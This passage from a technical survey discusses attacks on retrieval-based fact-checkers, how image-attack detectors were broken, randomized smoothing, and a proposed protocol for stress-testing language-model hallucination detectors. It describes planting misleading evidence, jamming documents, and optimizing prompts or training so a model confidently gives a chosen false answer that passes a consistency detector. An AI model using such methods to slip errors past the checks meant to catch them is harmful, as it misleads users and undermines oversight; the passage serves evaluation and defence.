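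In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) cite earlier attacks on GPT-4 that succeeded 90% to 99% of the time with five malicious passages per question. They built a less obvious attack on fact-checkers, in which a language model wrote five plausible but misleading sentences about each claim, such as a supposed company statement denying a true report. These sentences made up 3.1% of the evidence in one dataset and 7.4% in the other, but up to 35% of the sentences that the search returned.

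On the dataset with six possible verdicts, the fact-checker's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, fell from 0.280 to 0.148 in the worst case. With three verdicts, the losses ranged from 1% to 15%. Qazi and colleagues added the false sentences only to the evidence used to train the fact-checker, not to the evidence for the test claims. The experiment therefore measures lasting damage to a checker and gives little evidence of how an undamaged checker would handle a false document.

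The defence is itself a consistency check, applied to documents. It treats retrieved sentences as suspicious if they differ from the others in meaning or vocabulary, then discards the 10 most suspicious of 20. It removed 70% to 86% of the planted sentences, but discarding 10 at random would have removed about half. If an attacker planted enough similar sentences to outnumber the genuine ones, the filter could discard the genuine evidence instead.

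*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) describes "jamming" documents, which make correct evidence harder to find or use, so attackers don't always need a convincing false document. A test of a retrieval-based check should therefore vary the amount of bad evidence, as the benchmark *GPE* (2026) does, and record how quickly accuracy falls as that amount grows.

Calculations are harder to corrupt but work for fewer questions. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, took majority votes over 16 responses to each of 150 competition mathematics problems. They replaced some of the majority answers, using several agreement thresholds to decide when. Answers from executed programs corrected more errors than they introduced at every threshold tested, but the strictest thresholds allowed replacements on only a few questions, so those results are less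 certain. Answers from another model showed no clear advantage over using the more accurate model alone.

How a system combines the evidence also matters. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), replacing one of seven model judges with a separate verification procedure improved accuracy by more than ten percentage points when the judges had split four to three. But one vote can't overturn a unanimous panel, so this voting rule gives no protection against an error that all the judges share.

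### Image detectors trained on attacks

In 2020, Yin and colleagues published a detector that uses a separate network for each class to identify attacked images. During training, an attack alters each image to raise the scores that the wrong classes' networks give it, and the training then lowers those scores. In the first of two designs, an ordinary classifier chooses the label, and the network for that class accepts or rejects the image. The second design chooses the class whose network gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is low.

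Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defence to withstand their attacks. They then noticed that the original attack on the first design wasted effort on irrelevant networks, because only the network for the classifier's chosen label determines whether a picture passes. Their own attack picked one wrong class, made the classifier output it, and then raised the score from that class's network. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result.

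At a 5% false-positive rate and a limit of 8/255, the first design's accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. A similar attack reduced the second design's from 55% to 37%. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered the figures by only one more percentage point, so they are probably close to the true values.

These detectors therefore kept some robustness, whereas the noise test by Roth and colleagues caught none of the images from the strongest attack. But 37% was lower than an ordinary classifier achieved with standard adversarial training. The detectors also learned from labelled pictures. An equivalent for language models would need labelled examples of falsehoods that an attacker had made stable, and a signal other than agreement to identify them.

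### When agreement under noise proves something

Randomized smoothing uses noise to protect a classifier instead of to detect attacks. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each one, and outputs the most common label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that this majority label cannot change within a distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the probability of the most common label, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, then

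R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The worst case is a flat boundary between two classes. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the "cat" side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the image, a distance of 0.64. After any smaller change, even one chosen by an attacker who knows everything about the classifier, more than half of the copies still fall on the "cat" side.

For a CIFAR-10 image with colour values from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.64 corresponds to a typical change of about 3/255 per value. An attack that changes every value by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 1.74, well outside the guarantee. More noise can extend the radius but also makes the images harder to classify.

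The proof requires a reliable lower limit on pA, which takes many samples to establish. If ten out of ten noisy copies get the same label, the operator can be 99.9% confident only that pA is above 0.501, which gives a radius of about 0.001. If a hundred out of a hundred get the same label, the limit rises to 0.933 and the radius to 0.75. Semantic entropy usually uses ten samples, which would guarantee almost nothing even if they all matched.

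Even a large radius certifies only that the label is stable. If the majority label for an unmodified picture of a cat is "dog", the guarantee means that small changes to the picture won't correct the label. The guarantee also applies to only one fixed set of weights, so a model-side attacker could build a classifier whose wrong labels all have valid certificates.

Text has no equally natural radius. The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning changed, because adding "not" to "This drug is safe for children" reverses the meaning, while a good rewording can change every word and keep it. Distances between embeddings come from another model that can make mistakes, and Pawar and colleagues found that a wrong digit may barely change them.

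The proof for images also depends on knowing how much the noise around two nearby images overlaps, which can be calculated from the distance between them. There is no similar rule for calculating how much the possible rewordings of two prompts overlap. A proof could cover a fixed list of edits, such as approved synonyms, but an attacker who writes freely would not be limited to that list. MELON's proof similarly doesn't cover injected text optimized against the comparison.

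### A fair test for a language-model detector

A test of semantic entropy or SelfCheckGPT could take most of its rules from image research. The tester should start with questions that the model answers correctly and consistently, and choose a false answer for each in advance. Otherwise, errors that the model already repeats would count as successful attacks.

The attacker should know the detector's method, number of samples, temperature and threshold, but not its random draws. Repeating the test with an attacker who lacks those details would measure how much secrecy helps. For a cross-model check, the attacker should have access to the verifier, and the test should also include a verifier that the attacker has never queried.

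An attack succeeds only if the system returns the chosen false answer and the detector passes it. Lowering semantic entropy is a poor objective, because entropy also falls when the model settles on the correct answer. A better one is q, the probability that a single sample gives the false answer. If the detector accepts a split of nine to one or better, the chance that at least nine of ten samples are the false answer is

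q¹⁰ + 10q⁹(1 − q),

which is 1% when q is 0.5 and 74% when q is 0.9. Raising q always helps the attacker, so it meets the requirement of Tramèr and colleagues that a better value of the objective should mean a stronger attack.

The final score must come from new samples, because if an attacker tries 800 prompts that each have a q of 0.5, about nine will pass by luck. People, or a model that took no part in the search, should also confirm that each successful prompt still asks the original question.

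Tests should increase the compute budget until the success rate stops rising, and report results at, say, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 queries per question. Running the same search with the detector switched off would show how hard it is to make the model give a false answer at all, and therefore how much protection the detector adds. An attack with no limits should always succeed, so if a prompt that openly tells the model what to answer can't get past the detector, the attack's code may be faulty. For a model-side attack, the budget is the amount of training, and the test questions should include rewordings that the attacker did not train on.

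The operator should set the detection thresholds before the attack, at false-positive rates such as 1% and 5%. This takes thousands of true answers, because a 1% rate on 200 answers allows only two false positives. If the attacker changes the model's weights, testers should report the detection rate both at the original thresholds and at thresholds the operator has reset on the altered model.

Tests should report the model's accuracy alongside the detection rate, particularly when the model is trained against the detector, because a more accurate model can still pass more errors to users if detection gets worse. Comparing it with a second model, trained for equally long on correct labels, would show how much of the fall in detection comes from rewarding agreement. Tests should also count the correct answers that the detector withholds.

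Finally, the designers should publish their code and let another team run the attack. For all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied, the designers had released the code or shared it on request. Twelve of the teams acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the thirteenth did not reply.
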